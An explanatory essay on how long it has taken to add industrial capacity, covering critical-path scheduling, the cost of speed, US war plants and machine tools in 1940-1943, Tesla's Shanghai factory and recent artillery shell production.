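# How long historical bottlenecks took to relieve: plants, mines, power and trained workers

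## What a lead time measures and how it can be shortened

An economy's productive capacity is the most it can make in a given period with the factories, machines, mines, power stations and trained people it already has. Producing more requires new capacity, which takes months or years to add. The lead time is the time from the decision to add capacity until the new capacity starts producing. Economists have studied lead times mostly to explain why investment responds slowly to booms and slumps, while engineers and military planners have wanted to know how to shorten them. Governments faced the problem in wartime rearmament and in the Soviet five-year plans, and again in the 2020s, when they subsidised chip and battery factories. Each time, the practical question was much the same, namely how long a buyer willing to pay any price would still have to wait.

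### Stages and clocks

After the owner decides to build, engineers design the plant. The owner then gets permits, raises the money and orders the machines, and a builder puts up the building. Next, staff install and test the machines, a stage called commissioning. It ends with first output, when the plant makes its first usable unit. During the ramp that follows, production climbs to the planned rate while workers learn their jobs and engineers fix faults.

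An invented pump factory shows how much depends on the choice of clock.

| Stage | Begins (months after the decision) | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 0 | 8 |
| Permits and finance | 8 | 14 |
| Order and delivery of machines | 14 | 30 |
| Hiring a builder | 14 | 16 |
| Construction of the building | 16 | 28 |
| Installation and commissioning | 30 | 36 |
| Ramp to the planned rate | 36 | 48 |

The builder breaks ground in month 16 and hands over the building in month 28, so it can accurately say that construction took one year. The lead time, from decision to first output, is three years, and a customer who needs the full planned volume waits four years.

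Published figures also differ because they cover different periods. *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* (Millar, Oliner and Sichel, 2012) reviews the earlier measurements and notes the period each one covers. Mayer's 1960 survey of American industrial plants found 7 months of planning before construction started and 15 months from then to completion. Krainer (1968) counted from the board's approval to completion and got two to three years. *The Facts About Time* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) reported a "time-to-build" of about two years for new plants in most industries, but this was counted from the company's announcement of the plant, so it includes some of the planning. As Millar and colleagues describe them, none of these measurements includes the ramp-up.

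Millar and colleagues measured the planning time for more than 80,000 American offices, hotels, shops and warehouses, from about the hiring of an architect to the start of construction. The average was 17 months, or over 28 months when they weighted projects by cost. Factories seem to be planned faster. Brandsaas, Kurtzman and Nichols (2025) found in *From Plans to Starts* that about 75 per cent of American factory construction starts, by value, had spent less than a year in planning. Part of that gap may come from the data, since their records begin in 2019 and can understate the planning time of projects whose planning began earlier.

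Misreading what a lead time covers can also lead to blaming the wrong cause. The National Association of Home Builders, a trade body, reported in *Completion Time of Multifamily Projects Keeps Getting Longer* (2022) that the time from authorization to completion of American apartment buildings had risen since 2013, while the time from construction start to completion had lately stayed flat. The association blamed the burden of obtaining authorization, but the measured period starts only once authorization has been granted. The extra time must fall between authorization and the start of work, where finance or a shortage of builders could equally explain it.

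### The critical path

Kelley and Walker, working with the chemical company DuPont in the late 1950s, devised a method for finding which jobs set a project's total length. In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959), they drew each job as an arrow in a network. A job can start only when all the jobs it depends on have finished, so its earliest start is the latest of their finishing times. Calculating these times from the beginning of the network to the end gives the shortest possible time for the whole project. The critical path is the chain of dependent jobs that takes the longest, and a delay to any job on it delays the project. The other jobs have float, meaning time to spare.

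The pump factory reduces to four steps:

- design, permits and finance, 14 months;
- machines, 16 months, which can start only after the design and permits;
- the building, 14 months including the hiring of a builder, which also waits for the design and permits;
- commissioning, 6 months, which needs both the machines and the building.

The path through the machines takes 14 + 16 + 6 = 36 months. The path through the building takes 14 + 14 + 6 = 34, so the building has two months of float. If the owner doubles the building crew and cuts construction from twelve months to six, the finished building stands empty for eight months until the machines arrive, and first output still comes in month 36. If the owner instead pays the machine maker to deliver in 8 months rather than 16, that saves only two months, because the building is now the slower branch. The owner has to speed up both to reach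 14 + 8 + 6 = 28 months.

Extra workers therefore shorten a project when they work on a critical-path job that more people can share. Kelley and Walker gave the example of a job that could use ten men but has room for five. At the DuPont plant where they first tried the method, the company's regular schedulers had planned to bring in workers faster than the site could hold them. Some jobs cannot be divided at all, and Frederick Brooks, writing about software in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), compared them to pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it.

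The DuPont trial covered the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, which a team of six engineers broke into 393 jobs. About 10 per cent of the jobs were critical. Of 156 deliveries, seven were critical, and the regular schedulers had missed three of those. The team calculated that the company could finish two months early at no extra cost, and another two months early for 1 per cent more in direct costs. These savings were theoretical, since DuPont did not follow the team's schedule, and Kelley and Walker thought that padding or rough estimates in the original plan could explain the first two months. Even so, the result is a good argument against a crash programme that speeds up every job, because it would spend money on the roughly 90 per cent of jobs that were not delaying completion.

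### Ways to shorten a project

The simplest way to shorten a lead time is to work longer hours. *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) cites the Pentagon, where builders worked around the clock during the Second World War, and Tesla's battery factory near Reno, where 1,000 people worked seven days a week in two shifts in 2016. Financial incentives alone can speed up work, even without an emergency. *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) compared road contracts awarded partly for a short promised completion time with similar contracts awarded on price. Builders finished the first group 30 to 40 per cent faster.

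Overlap means starting a later step before an earlier one has finished. The pump company could order its machines in month 10 and hire its builder in month 12, while the permits are still pending, then start building in month 14, when the permits arrive. The machines and building would both be ready in month 26, and first output would come in month 32. That is four months sooner, although no step has gone faster. The risk is that the company has to redo work or, in the worst case, has machines it isn't permitted to use.

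An owner who copies a finished design skips most of the design stage and can order machines on the first day. Staff also know the earlier plant's faults, which helps them commission the new one. Engineers still have to adapt the foundations and connections to the new site.

Giving a project first claim on materials and machines shortens its lead time but delays the projects that were ahead of it. A government can therefore speed up a few chosen projects a great deal, but it gains much less from this when it is trying to expand everything at once.

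Governments have the most direct power over the permitting stage. Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2025), in *Shovel Ready Projects and Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, found that planning takes about a year on average in most large Californian cities, roughly double the time in a typical large Texan one. Millar and colleagues estimated that, other things equal, planning takes nearly ten months longer in the American counties with the most expensive houses than in those with the cheapest. They attributed this to closer scrutiny by homeowners with a lot at stake. Projects that their developers had put on hold at some point took about 25 months longer to plan. Waiving permits would not shorten that delay, but a guaranteed customer might.

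Owners can also shorten the lead time by lowering their standards and accepting a temporary building, fewer tests or more danger to workers. This leads to repairs, accidents and early replacement later. Such a plant is a somewhat different product, so its building time is not directly comparable to that of an ordinary plant.

Some of the quickest results come from using existing stock: idle factories, spare machines, serviced land and trained staff. Brownfield capacity, which is added at an existing site, starts with much of this in place, unlike greenfield capacity, which is built on a new site. Finished plans are also a form of stock. American factory construction starts peaked around August 2022, when the CHIPS Act and the Inflation Reduction Act became law with large subsidies for chips and clean energy. Brandsaas and colleagues traced that peak to projects that had entered planning before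 the laws passed. Glancy and colleagues found a similar pattern across American cities, where rising property prices led to more building in places that already had many projects in planning. Once developers have used up that stock, the next project takes the full lead time.

Suppose the pump company uses all of these methods. It copies a design, so it can order machines on the first day. The machine maker works three shifts, has first claim on steel, and delivers in 8 months. Meanwhile, engineers adapt the plans to the site in 2 months, the government waives the permits, and the builder then takes 5 months. Commissioning takes 3 months after the machines arrive. The critical path runs through the machines and takes 8 + 3 = 11 months. If nobody can do these steps any faster, 11 months is the serial floor, the time that remains on the critical path when money, labour and priority are no longer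 limits. The machine maker's 8 months have their own critical path, which runs back through its suppliers towards the mine.

The compression ratio is ordinary time divided by emergency time for the same kind of project, here 36 months / 11 months, or about 3.3. Both times must start and end at the same points in the project. Construction alone fell from 12 months to 5, a ratio of 2.4. Dividing the ordinary lead time of 36 months by the emergency construction time of 5 would give a ratio above 7 and badly overstate the speedup.

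### What speed costs

Planners call paying to shorten a job "crashing" it. In Kelley and Walker's model, each job has a normal duration, at which its direct cost is lowest, and a crash duration, which is the shortest possible at any price. To shorten the whole project, the planner starts with the job that costs least to speed up on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent jobs. Before long another path becomes just as long, and the planner must pay to shorten both. Each further month saved therefore costs at least as much as the one before, until every job on a critical path is at its crash duration and the project can't be shortened further.

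Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, generalized the idea to help explain why a firm's rivals cannot simply buy what it has built up, such as know-how or a reputation. Part of their explanation was "time compression diseconomies", which are diminishing returns when time is the fixed input. A company that spends a given sum on research each year learns more than one that spends twice as much each year for half as long. A student may learn less in a one-year business course than in a two-year course, even if the school doubles every input except time.

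*The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* derives the extra cost of finishing a project faster from diminishing returns to effort. Suppose, for illustration, that monthly progress grows with the square root of the crew's size, because people get in each other's way. Doubling the pace then takes four times the crew for half as long, which doubles the wage bill. Finishing in a quarter of the time takes sixteen times the crew and quadruples the wage bill.

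*Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) estimated the relation between time and cost for 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010. Only 12 per cent fitted the theory that finishing sooner costs more. In about 88 per cent, going faster would have lowered the cost, and on average a project finished a month sooner would have cost $6.3 million less. This agrees with DuPont's two free months, because ordinary schedules contain slack and cutting it saves money. But the estimates describe modest changes around the pace that firms had chosen, so they do not show what it costs to halve a schedule. The Pentagon offers limited evidence on that question. It was budgeted at $35 million and finally cost $63 million, but the overrun includes the cost of other changes to the building as well as the cost of speed.

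Fernandes and Rigato have more direct evidence that ordinary building times are partly a choice. After the Indian central bank began large audits of commercial banks in 2015, the affected banks lent less. Firms that depended on those banks started fewer projects but finished the ones already under way sooner, especially those that seemed nearest to completion. Construction technology had not changed. An ordinary lead time is therefore a poor guide to the serial floor, and a closer estimate has to come from projects whose owners were desperate to finish quickly.

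Learning seems harder to speed up than building. Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021), in *The origins of time compression diseconomies*, found that British fertility clinics had lower success rates when they had gained their experience faster, and that the difference was larger in clinics that mainly treated complex cases. The same problem arises during a new plant's ramp-up, when the machines are in place but the staff are still new.

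### Biases in the historical record

People remember the Pentagon, Ford's Willow Run bomber plant and the hospitals that Wuhan put up within weeks in 2020 because they were fast. Fewer people write books about emergency projects that ran late. An average of the famous cases will therefore be too short for emergency projects in general, though the cases still show what is possible. Projects known for their delays can make estimates too long. *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build* (Jeon and Nishihara, 2025) uses the example of the Finnish reactor Olkiluoto 3, which began construction in 2005, was due for completion in 2009 and was finished in 2022.

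Completion times vary widely even without the famous cases. In Fernandes and Rigato's Indian data, on projects ranging from steel plants to irrigation canals, the median time to completion was 2.5 years and the mean 3.5, and one project in ten took ten years or more. A programme that needs all of its plants has to wait for the slowest, so the average understates how long it will take.

Abandoned projects are a bigger problem, because they never get a completion date and so drop out of most averages. Glancy and colleagues found that American developers abandon nearly half of the commercial projects they begin to plan, and larger ones more often, but complete over 99 per cent of those they begin to build. The bias is therefore tiny for construction times and large for lead times counted from the first plans, at least for offices, shops and apartments in peacetime. Projects still waiting to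 start construction cause a related error, because a sample of only started projects leaves out those that take longest to plan. Millar and colleagues corrected for this by counting each unstarted project as having taken at least as long as it had already waited.

The hardest bias to correct comes from leaving out preparation done before the official start. In DuPont's trial, timing began when engineers had already done about 30 per cent of the design. Millar and colleagues left out the phase before a developer hires an architect because they could date its beginning for only about 12,000 projects, compared with nearly 90,000 for the planning phase that follows. The omission can matter more in emergencies, because the fastest projects are often those for which someone had already drawn the plans, chosen the site or trained the crew.

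## Building factories and bringing them to full output

### The peacetime average

The two-year average for new American factories comes from Koeva Brooks, who collected newspaper and trade-journal reports on the plants of companies in Compustat, a database of company accounts. Mayer's survey, from forty years earlier, also covered extensions to existing plants and gave nearly the same total, 22 months.

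In Koeva Brooks's data, large projects generally took no longer than small ones. This makes sense if extra size mostly adds work that can be done in parallel. For example, a builder can put ten crews on ten sections of a big plant without making the critical path much longer. The finding may not apply to very small plants, because the data come from press reports, which mostly cover large ones.

Booms and slumps made no difference either, which is more surprising, since one would expect machine makers and builders to fall behind when everyone orders at once. Perhaps peacetime booms are too mild to cause long queues. The result is little reason to expect short queues in an economy that tries to double its number of factories, which is roughly what the United States attempted after 1940.

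Only 9 per cent of the firms in Koeva Brooks's study delayed or abandoned their plants, whereas developers abandon nearly half of the offices, shops and hotels they begin to plan. Companies probably announce a factory only once they have more or less committed to it, so two years is the usual wait after a firm commitment.

### American war plants, 1940 to 1944

On 16 May 1940, six days after Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, President Roosevelt called for American factories to make 50,000 aircraft a year, 25 times their 1939 output. A hundred days later the government had ordered 343, according to Brian Potter's history *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (2024). Congress was still debating whether to lift a cap on profits and let companies write off new factories faster, and manufacturers were reluctant to build huge plants they might need for only a few years.

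Finance delayed plant construction in the summer of 1940. This delay largely disappeared once the government took over the risk by paying for the plants itself, often through a new agency called the Defense Plant Corporation, and letting companies run them. By the end of the war, the government owned about 90 per cent of American aircraft manufacturing capacity.

The table gives approximate dates for five large war plants. "First output" means the first complete tank, bomber or engine, or the first batch of powder or rubber.

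| Plant | Decision | Groundbreaking | First output | High-volume output | Decision to first output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit tank arsenal (Chrysler) | summer 1940 | September 1940 | April 1941 | end of 1941 | about 10 months |
| Indiana Ordnance Works, smokeless powder (DuPont) | July 1940 | late summer 1940 | spring 1941 | by 1942 | about 9 months |
| Willow Run, B-24 bombers (Ford) | early 1941 | spring 1941 | September 1942 | spring 1944 | about 20 months |
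| Synthetic rubber plant at Institute, West Virginia | early 1942 | spring 1942 | spring 1943 | by 1944 | 12 to 15 months |
| Dodge Chicago, engines for B-29 bombers (Chrysler) | early 1942 | mid-1942 | early 1944 | second half of 1944 | about 2 years |

The powder works, the rubber plant and the tank arsenal took much less time than the peacetime average. Willow Run and Dodge Chicago were barely faster than average, if at all, although they had the same government backing and were run by two of the country's best mass producers. There is no fair compression ratio for Willow Run, because nobody had built a bomber factory on that scale in peacetime.

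The product probably explains the difference. Powder and rubber plants make a uniform material, and much of their equipment repeats from one line to the next. DuPont had made smokeless powder for decades and could start the first line while builders were still working on others. A bomber needs many thousands of different parts, each with its own tools, and assembly stops if any part is missing.

Putting up the building was rarely the slow part. Potter reports that builders finished some aircraft factories in as little as 30 days. For one Chrysler factory, the designers replaced scarce steel with reinforced concrete, which the crew poured into forms that they rolled from one section to the next. As materials ran short, the War Department relaxed its warehouse specifications and put up temporary structures, and sometimes open sheds, according to R. Christopher Goodwin & Associates' *Historic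 Context for Department of Defense (DoD) World War II Permanent Construction* (1997).

Goodwin & Associates also describe a depot near Ogden, Utah, that the Army began building in January 1940 to peacetime standards, in brick and other masonry. By December 1941 the first buildings were only just complete, and the depot was little more than a few empty warehouses. It took on the complete overhaul of B-24s in February 1943, and by the end of that year it was repairing one bomber a day. Some of the early slowness must reflect a lack of urgency, but even in the middle of the war the depot took most of a year to reach that rate, though overhauling a B-24 is far simpler than building one.

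### Drawings, tools and the ramp

A factory needs an exact drawing of each part before toolmakers can make the dies that shape it and the fixtures that hold it in place. Small aircraft makers had managed with incomplete drawings because their foremen knew the missing details. When Ford took on the B-24, Potter writes, it found drawings for only about 80 per cent of the aircraft, and many of those contradicted one another. Ford redrew the whole bomber, replacing 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow.

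Tooling was as big a job. At another Ford plant, which made aircraft engines under licence, existing tools met only a tenth of the company's needs, and it had to make or buy the rest. Even a factory full of machines could make nothing until it had the right dies and fixtures. The next section covers the wait for the machine tools themselves.

In the tank programme, design work limited how soon production could begin. *Historical Procurement Timescales*, an amateur compilation from reference books, dates the start of the M3 medium tank to 13 June 1940, when the Army set out its requirements. Engineers finished the detailed design on 1 February 1941, five months after Chrysler had broken ground on its tank arsenal in Detroit. The arsenal's first pilot tank reached the Army's proving ground at Aberdeen, Maryland, on 5 May. Chrysler could only work this fast by overlapping design, construction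 and tooling. Output of the M3 from all makers peaked at 738 tanks in June 1942, two years after the Army set out its requirements.

The Army had its requirements for the M3's successor, the M4 Sherman, ready at the end of August 1940, but the design team at Aberdeen was busy with the M3 drawings and began the detailed design only in February 1941. More factory space would not have shortened that five-month delay. Production started in February 1942 and peaked that December at 2,433 tanks a month. Changing an existing tank was much quicker. Ford began making a version of the Sherman with a new engine five months after the Army authorized it.

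Even experienced companies were too optimistic about these steps. In July 1941 the aircraft maker Douglas offered to build 500 A-26 bombers. Douglas said that if the government signed by mid-August, the first would be ready in January 1943, 17 months after signing, and output would reach 50 a month by September 1943. The government signed at the end of October 1941, and the Army Air Forces accepted the first production aircraft in September 1943, more than 22 months after signing. The busiest period of production began in December 1944.

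Aircraft took longer still, counting from the start of design. According to Potter, most types that the United States used in the war took two to three years to get from there to the fifth aircraft, and nearly all then took more than another year to reach the five-hundredth. Almost every type that American factories built in large numbers was therefore already in design before June 1940. If the United States had started designing its aircraft only after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it would have had few of them before 1944.

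Design changes caused part of the delay after the fifth aircraft. Mass production works best when engineers freeze the design, but pilots kept finding faults and the enemy kept improving its aircraft. Engineers made 900 changes to the B-29 bomber before large-scale production began. Chrysler made more than 6,000 changes to the aircraft engine it was building, which generated nearly 50,000 change orders.

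The manufacturers kept the assembly lines moving by sending finished aircraft to separate modification centres, where crews took them apart to fit the latest changes. This was wasteful, and in one case workers spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build. Factory output figures therefore overstate how many aircraft were ready to fight.

The rest of the ramp-up consisted of learning to build with less labour. In 1941 Boeing needed over 140,000 hours of labour to assemble a B-17 bomber, and by 1944 it needed fewer than 20,000. Manufacturers split skilled jobs into simple steps, redesigned tools so that one person could do the work of two, and began moving each aircraft along a line instead of assembling it in one place. Those methods let a workforce of the same size make seven times as many bombers, but managers could not have bought the methods in 1941 because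 nobody had worked them out yet.

Ford's Willow Run plant had the most famous ramp-up, and one of the slowest. Ford had promised a bomber an hour. Potter notes that the plant produced almost nothing in its first two years and took longer to reach volume production than many established aircraft makers. By the spring of 1944, according to MiGFlug's *When America Built a Bomber Every Hour* (2026), a B-24 was leaving the line about every 63 minutes. That was three years after groundbreaking, and by then the Army wanted the larger B-29. Ford had set up its line for very high volume, so each bomber took little labour once the line worked, but the first ones were delayed. In a short emergency, a cruder factory might have been more useful.

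Total American munitions output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944 (Gropman 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*), about three and a half years after Roosevelt's request. Gropman attributes this to the country's raw materials, skilled workers and distance from enemy bombers rather than to a miracle, and argues that it could have gone faster. Five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, and the government did not set up its final agency for directing the war economy until May 1943. The three and a half years therefore include much political delay, and the minimum time for the steps that had to happen in sequence must have been shorter.

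### The head start from British and French orders

Counting from May 1940 also makes the American expansion look faster than it was. Britain and France had been buying American aircraft since 1938, and their money had already started the expansion. Britain's first large order, for up to 250 Hudson bombers from Lockheed, was worth $25 million. Lockheed, which then had annual revenue of $2 million to $3 million, quickly doubled its workforce.

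France paid in advance for engines from Pratt & Whitney, which used the cash to double the floor space of its Connecticut factory. A similar French investment let Wright, the other large engine maker, triple its space. By 1940 the French and British governments had ordered more than 6,000 aircraft and put $72 million into American aircraft factories. Employment in the industry had tripled since 1938.

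Potter cites an estimate that these investments brought the whole expansion forward by a year. No one can check the estimate directly, because it depends on what American companies would have done without the orders, but it is plausible. The quicker plants in the table took about a year to get from decision to first output, and by the summer of 1940 the aircraft makers already had the new buildings and the staff to run them. North American Aviation, for example, grew from 150 employees in 1935 to 3,400 in 1939, partly because of British orders for a training aircraft. By Pearl Harbor it had 23,000, many of them presumably learning from people trained with money from the earlier orders.

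The car industry gave the United States a second, much larger head start. It built about 56 per cent of the more than 800,000 aircraft engines the country made during the war. Its managers, toolmakers and suppliers had decades of experience in mass production, though they had to learn to work to much finer tolerances. A country without such an industry could copy the American factory buildings in a few months and still be far behind.

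### Tesla's Shanghai plant

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is the best-known recent example of a factory built quickly. The often-quoted figure of 168 days counts working days from the permits to a finished plant, which is about eight months on the calendar. Tesla signed its agreement with the city in July 2018, broke ground in January 2019, was building trial cars by October, and handed the first cars to employees at the end of December. The time from the agreement to the trial cars was about 15 months.

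Tesla's Shanghai factory was about twice as fast as normal, rather than the more than four times that comes from dividing the peacetime average of two years by 168 calendar days. For construction alone, Mayer's 15 months against Tesla's eight gives a ratio of 1.9. Comparing the two-year average with the 15 months Tesla took from agreement to trial production gives 1.6, which slightly understates Tesla's speed because Koeva Brooks's measure ends when construction does.

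Conditions also favored Tesla in Shanghai. The city government sped up the permits, and Chinese banks lent the money. Most importantly, Tesla was copying a product, the Model 3, which it had been making in California since 2017. There it had aimed to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017 but didn't reach that rate until the middle of 2018. In Shanghai it could use what it had learned, and at first it imported many of the parts. By January 2020 the plant could make about 3,000 cars a week, roughly the planned rate for its first phase. This ramp took about three months, compared with a year and a half at Willow Run, which suggests that much of an ordinary ramp is spent solving problems that a copy can avoid.

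### American artillery shells since 2022

The United States has had much less success with 155 mm artillery shells, a far simpler product. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian army fired these shells much faster than its Western suppliers could make them. The US Army was then getting about 14,000 a month. In March 2023 it was aiming for 85,000 a month by 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Boost 155mm Ammo Production To 85,000 Rounds Per Month*. It later raised the goal to 100,000 a month and brought the deadline forward to October 2025.

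By March 2026, five months after that deadline, the rate was 36,000 a month, according to an evaluation by the Pentagon's inspector general cited in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). Production had risen by a factor of about 2.6 in four years, compared with a planned factor of 7.

Making a shell takes two kinds of plant. One forges and machines the hollow steel body (the "projectile metal parts"), and the other fills it with explosive and packs it. The inspector general put most of the blame on the metal parts plants.

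| Plant making shell bodies | Planned monthly rate | Monthly rate in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas (new) | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

Together, the four plants were making 10,000 more shell bodies a month than the Army was receiving as finished shells. Some bodies may have been going into stock, or the two figures may measure slightly different things. If not, a later step in the process was also holding up production.

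Mesquite accounts for more than half of the missing shell bodies. The Army signed a contract for the plant in late 2022 with General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, an experienced ammunition maker that also runs the Scranton and Wilkes-Barre plants. The company proposed to adapt unusual equipment and use an unproven process. Army officials knew this was risky but accepted it because the equipment was already available and could spare them the wait for new machines. The Army also wanted a plant that could switch between calibres from 60 mm to 155 mm with little changeover, according to a statement quoted by TWZ (2026).

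Within seven months the contractor for the Mesquite plant was missing milestones. The plant officially opened in 2024, but its equipment did not meet the contract's technical requirements, and in August 2025 the Army ordered work to stop while the two sides looked for a solution. By March 2026, more than three years after the contract and at a cost of $469 million, the plant had not made a single usable shell body. By comparison, the Detroit tank arsenal produced its first tank ten months after the decision to build the arsenal. Chrysler also built that plant for a new product, but its engineers understood the machines and methods they used.

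At Mesquite, the Army ordered unproven machines that could be delivered sooner, but it probably waited longer for shells than it would have with proven ones. Upgrading an old plant did not guarantee full output either. Trouble with new equipment at Scranton left the plant 20,000 shells a month short.

The Army now plans to get 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from other suppliers by December 2028. If the three older plants also meet their targets, total output would reach 100,000 a month, more than three years late. The inspector general doubted the plan because the Army had not explained how a plant that was producing nothing would reach its target. The Army's first goal, 85,000 a month by 2028, now looks much more realistic than the one that replaced it.

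The Army was also slow to start some of the work. In August 2025, three and a half years after the invasion of Ukraine, it awarded a $635 million contract to design, build and commission a new artillery complex at its ammunition plant in Iowa (Chambers 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). The contract lets the builder begin before the two sides have agreed the final terms. This saves some months, but the Army could have saved many more by ordering earlier.

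In Germany, the arms maker Rheinmetall got further with a plant of almost the same size. Its shell factory at Unterlüß has a planned capacity of 350,000 a year, or about 29,000 a month. UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands* (2026) gives the construction time as 15 months, ending with the official opening in August 2025. Rheinmetall expected to make 140,000 shells there in 2026 and to reach full capacity in 2027. If it keeps to that schedule, reaching full capacity will take at least as long as building the plant did.

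In France, the weak point is the supply of hollow shell bodies. In November 2026 the government ordered an expansion of the country's main shell plant from 60,000 shells a year to 150,000 in 2029, with new lines for machining shells and filling them with explosive. But La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026) reports that the only French company able to make the bodies had entered receivership a few weeks earlier. The new lines will be little use unless the government finds a buyer for that company or another source of shell bodies.

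## Machine tools and the wait for production equipment

At Mesquite, the US Army accepted an unproven process partly to avoid waiting for new machines. Much of the equipment that tank, engine and shell factories wait for is machine tools, power-driven machines that shape metal. Lathes, grinders and milling machines cut it, while presses and drop hammers squeeze or beat it into shape. Factories use machine tools to make the metal parts of nearly every other machine, from power-station turbines to the lithography machines that print chips, and to make more machine tools.

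The machine tool industry was small, though many other industries depended on it. According to the Senate Select Committee on Small Business' *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952), about 300 American companies built machine tools, with an average of 200 to 250 workers each. Together they sold about $300 million of tools in a normal year, roughly what one large car maker sold in a month.

### Why toolmakers expand slowly

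Machine tools last for decades, which makes demand for them very uneven. Suppose a country's factories have 1,000 milling machines of mixed ages, and each lasts 20 years, the life that American tax guidance then assumed. The factories buy 50 replacements a year. If they decide to double their stock within two years, orders rise by 500 a year to 550, eleven times the usual number. Two years later orders fall back to 50, because the new machines will not wear out for nearly two decades. A toolmaker that had expanded to meet the boom would then have eleven times the capacity it needed.

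This helps explain why most American toolmakers resisted pressure to expand in 1940 and wanted to ration their customers instead, as Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy* reported.

A toolmaker that wants to expand needs machine tools itself, and each one it keeps leaves one fewer for customers. The best figures on this are British and come from HyperWar's *Estimated Total Requirements of Machine Tools, 1942–45*, a table from the official history of the war. Makers of machine tools and small tools needed 11,000 of the 111,000 machines that Britain required for 1942, or about 10 per cent. Their share fell to 4 per cent in 1943 and less than 1 per cent in 1945. It was probably higher in the first years of rearmament, but by 1942 the industry's own needs took only a modest part of its output.

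Skilled labour seems to have been a tighter limit. Machine tools start as heavy castings, and fitters scrape and adjust the parts until they move accurately, a skill that takes years to learn. In the autumn of 1951, Time described even standard milling machines as virtually handmade. Cincinnati Milling Machine, the largest American toolmaker, finished only ten or twelve of them a week. Makers also lacked bearings, valves and clutches, and a finished machine could sit on the shop floor because it lacked an electric starter.

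Warner & Swasey, a lathe maker in Cleveland, had 600 production workers in June 1950 and hired nearly 1,000 people in the second half of the year. It had too few experienced workers to train them all, and its measure of efficiency fell from 90 to 57. If all the recruits went into production and stayed, the production workforce grew about 2.7-fold but output only 1.7-fold. Many recruits to the industry did not stay. Bullard, another lathe maker, hired about 2,900 people in the fourteen months to February 1952 and lost about 1,500.

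### American output from 1939 to 1943

| Year | American machine tool output | Multiple of 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | $200 million | 1 |
| 1940 | $400–450 million | 2 to 2.3 |
| 1941 | $775–840 million | 3.9 to 4.2 |
| 1942 | $1,540 million | 7.7 |

The machine tool industry was already busy in 1939, since $200 million had counted as a big year in 1937. Foreign buyers then helped start the expansion, as they did in aircraft. In spring 1940, Time put the best guess for exports at close to half of output, compared with the usual 20 to 25 per cent.

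Toolmakers added only 30 per cent to their floor space in 1940, while their sales more than doubled. Apart from any rise in prices, most of the first year's sales growth must therefore have come from using existing workshops more intensively. They still had capacity to spare in May 1941. *Army may send skilled men back to work* (1941) reports that William Knudsen, the former car executive who ran the government's production office, was appealing to them that month to begin working three shifts, seven days a week.

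Between 1939 and 1941 the machine tool industry's workforce grew from 43,000 to 110,000. By Pearl Harbor in December 1941, toolmakers were delivering $100 million worth of tools a month, half of what they had delivered in all of 1939. The government's new War Production Board then asked for $166 million a month in 1942, according to Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*. Even with top priority and government money, the industry averaged about $128 million, almost a quarter less than the board had requested.

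Some accounts give much larger multiples. Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942), a New Zealand newspaper report, covers the War Production Board's announcement in December 1942 that output was fifteen times that of 1939. It also reports a backlog of over $1 billion in orders, which toolmakers would need nine months to fill. That implies output of at least $111 million a month, or $1.3 billion a year, which is closer to seven times the 1939 figure. The Board may have been comparing a good month with a poor one, or counting something other than value.

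The Senate committee's figure of more than ten times is easier to explain, because it compares wartime output with the pre-war average rather than with 1939, an unusually good year. Potter's fiftyfold increase would have to start from about $30 million a year, and so from a far worse year than 1939. It is also implausible as a count of machines. American Machinist's *1940s* (2000) puts the number of machine tools made during the war at about 800,000. Even if toolmakers had built half of them in a single year, a fiftyfold rise would mean that they had made only 8,000 in 1939, at an average price of $25,000, when a production lathe cost about $9,000. The best estimate of growth from the eve of the war to the peak is a factor of seven or eight.

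Much smaller differences, such as the one between the two totals for 1941, may come from what each source includes. *Metalworking Machinery, 1860—1920* explains that the toolmakers' trade association counted only machines that cut metal, while the Census counted all metalworking machinery.

The machine tool backlog, measured as unfilled orders divided by monthly output, was about a year of work at full capacity at the end of 1940 and nine months in December 1942. Output roughly tripled in between, but orders grew so much that the wait fell by only a quarter.

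The shortage probably ended during 1943. Without new orders, toolmakers would have cleared the December backlog by about September 1943. American Machinist dates peak production to 1942, and output probably would not have fallen afterwards if buyers had still urgently needed tools. Some firms peaked later, including Warner & Swasey, whose output rose from 80 machines a month in 1939 to 300 in mid-1941 and 750 in mid-1943. According to Potter, the main limit on aircraft production shifted from factories and machine tools to materials and then to labour. Total munitions output peaked about a year after machine tool output.

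### From tool order to battlefield

Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?*, published in 1942, traced the weapons then in use back to the machines that made them. Factories had built most of the weapons about six months earlier. Those factories had begun operating in 1941 with machine tools ordered late in 1940. For a weapon in use in mid-1942, that means about a year from ordering the tools to finishing the weapon, and another six months before soldiers had it in the field.

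These delays follow one another on the critical path, so they add up. Paying for faster shipping could shorten the last six months but not the first year.

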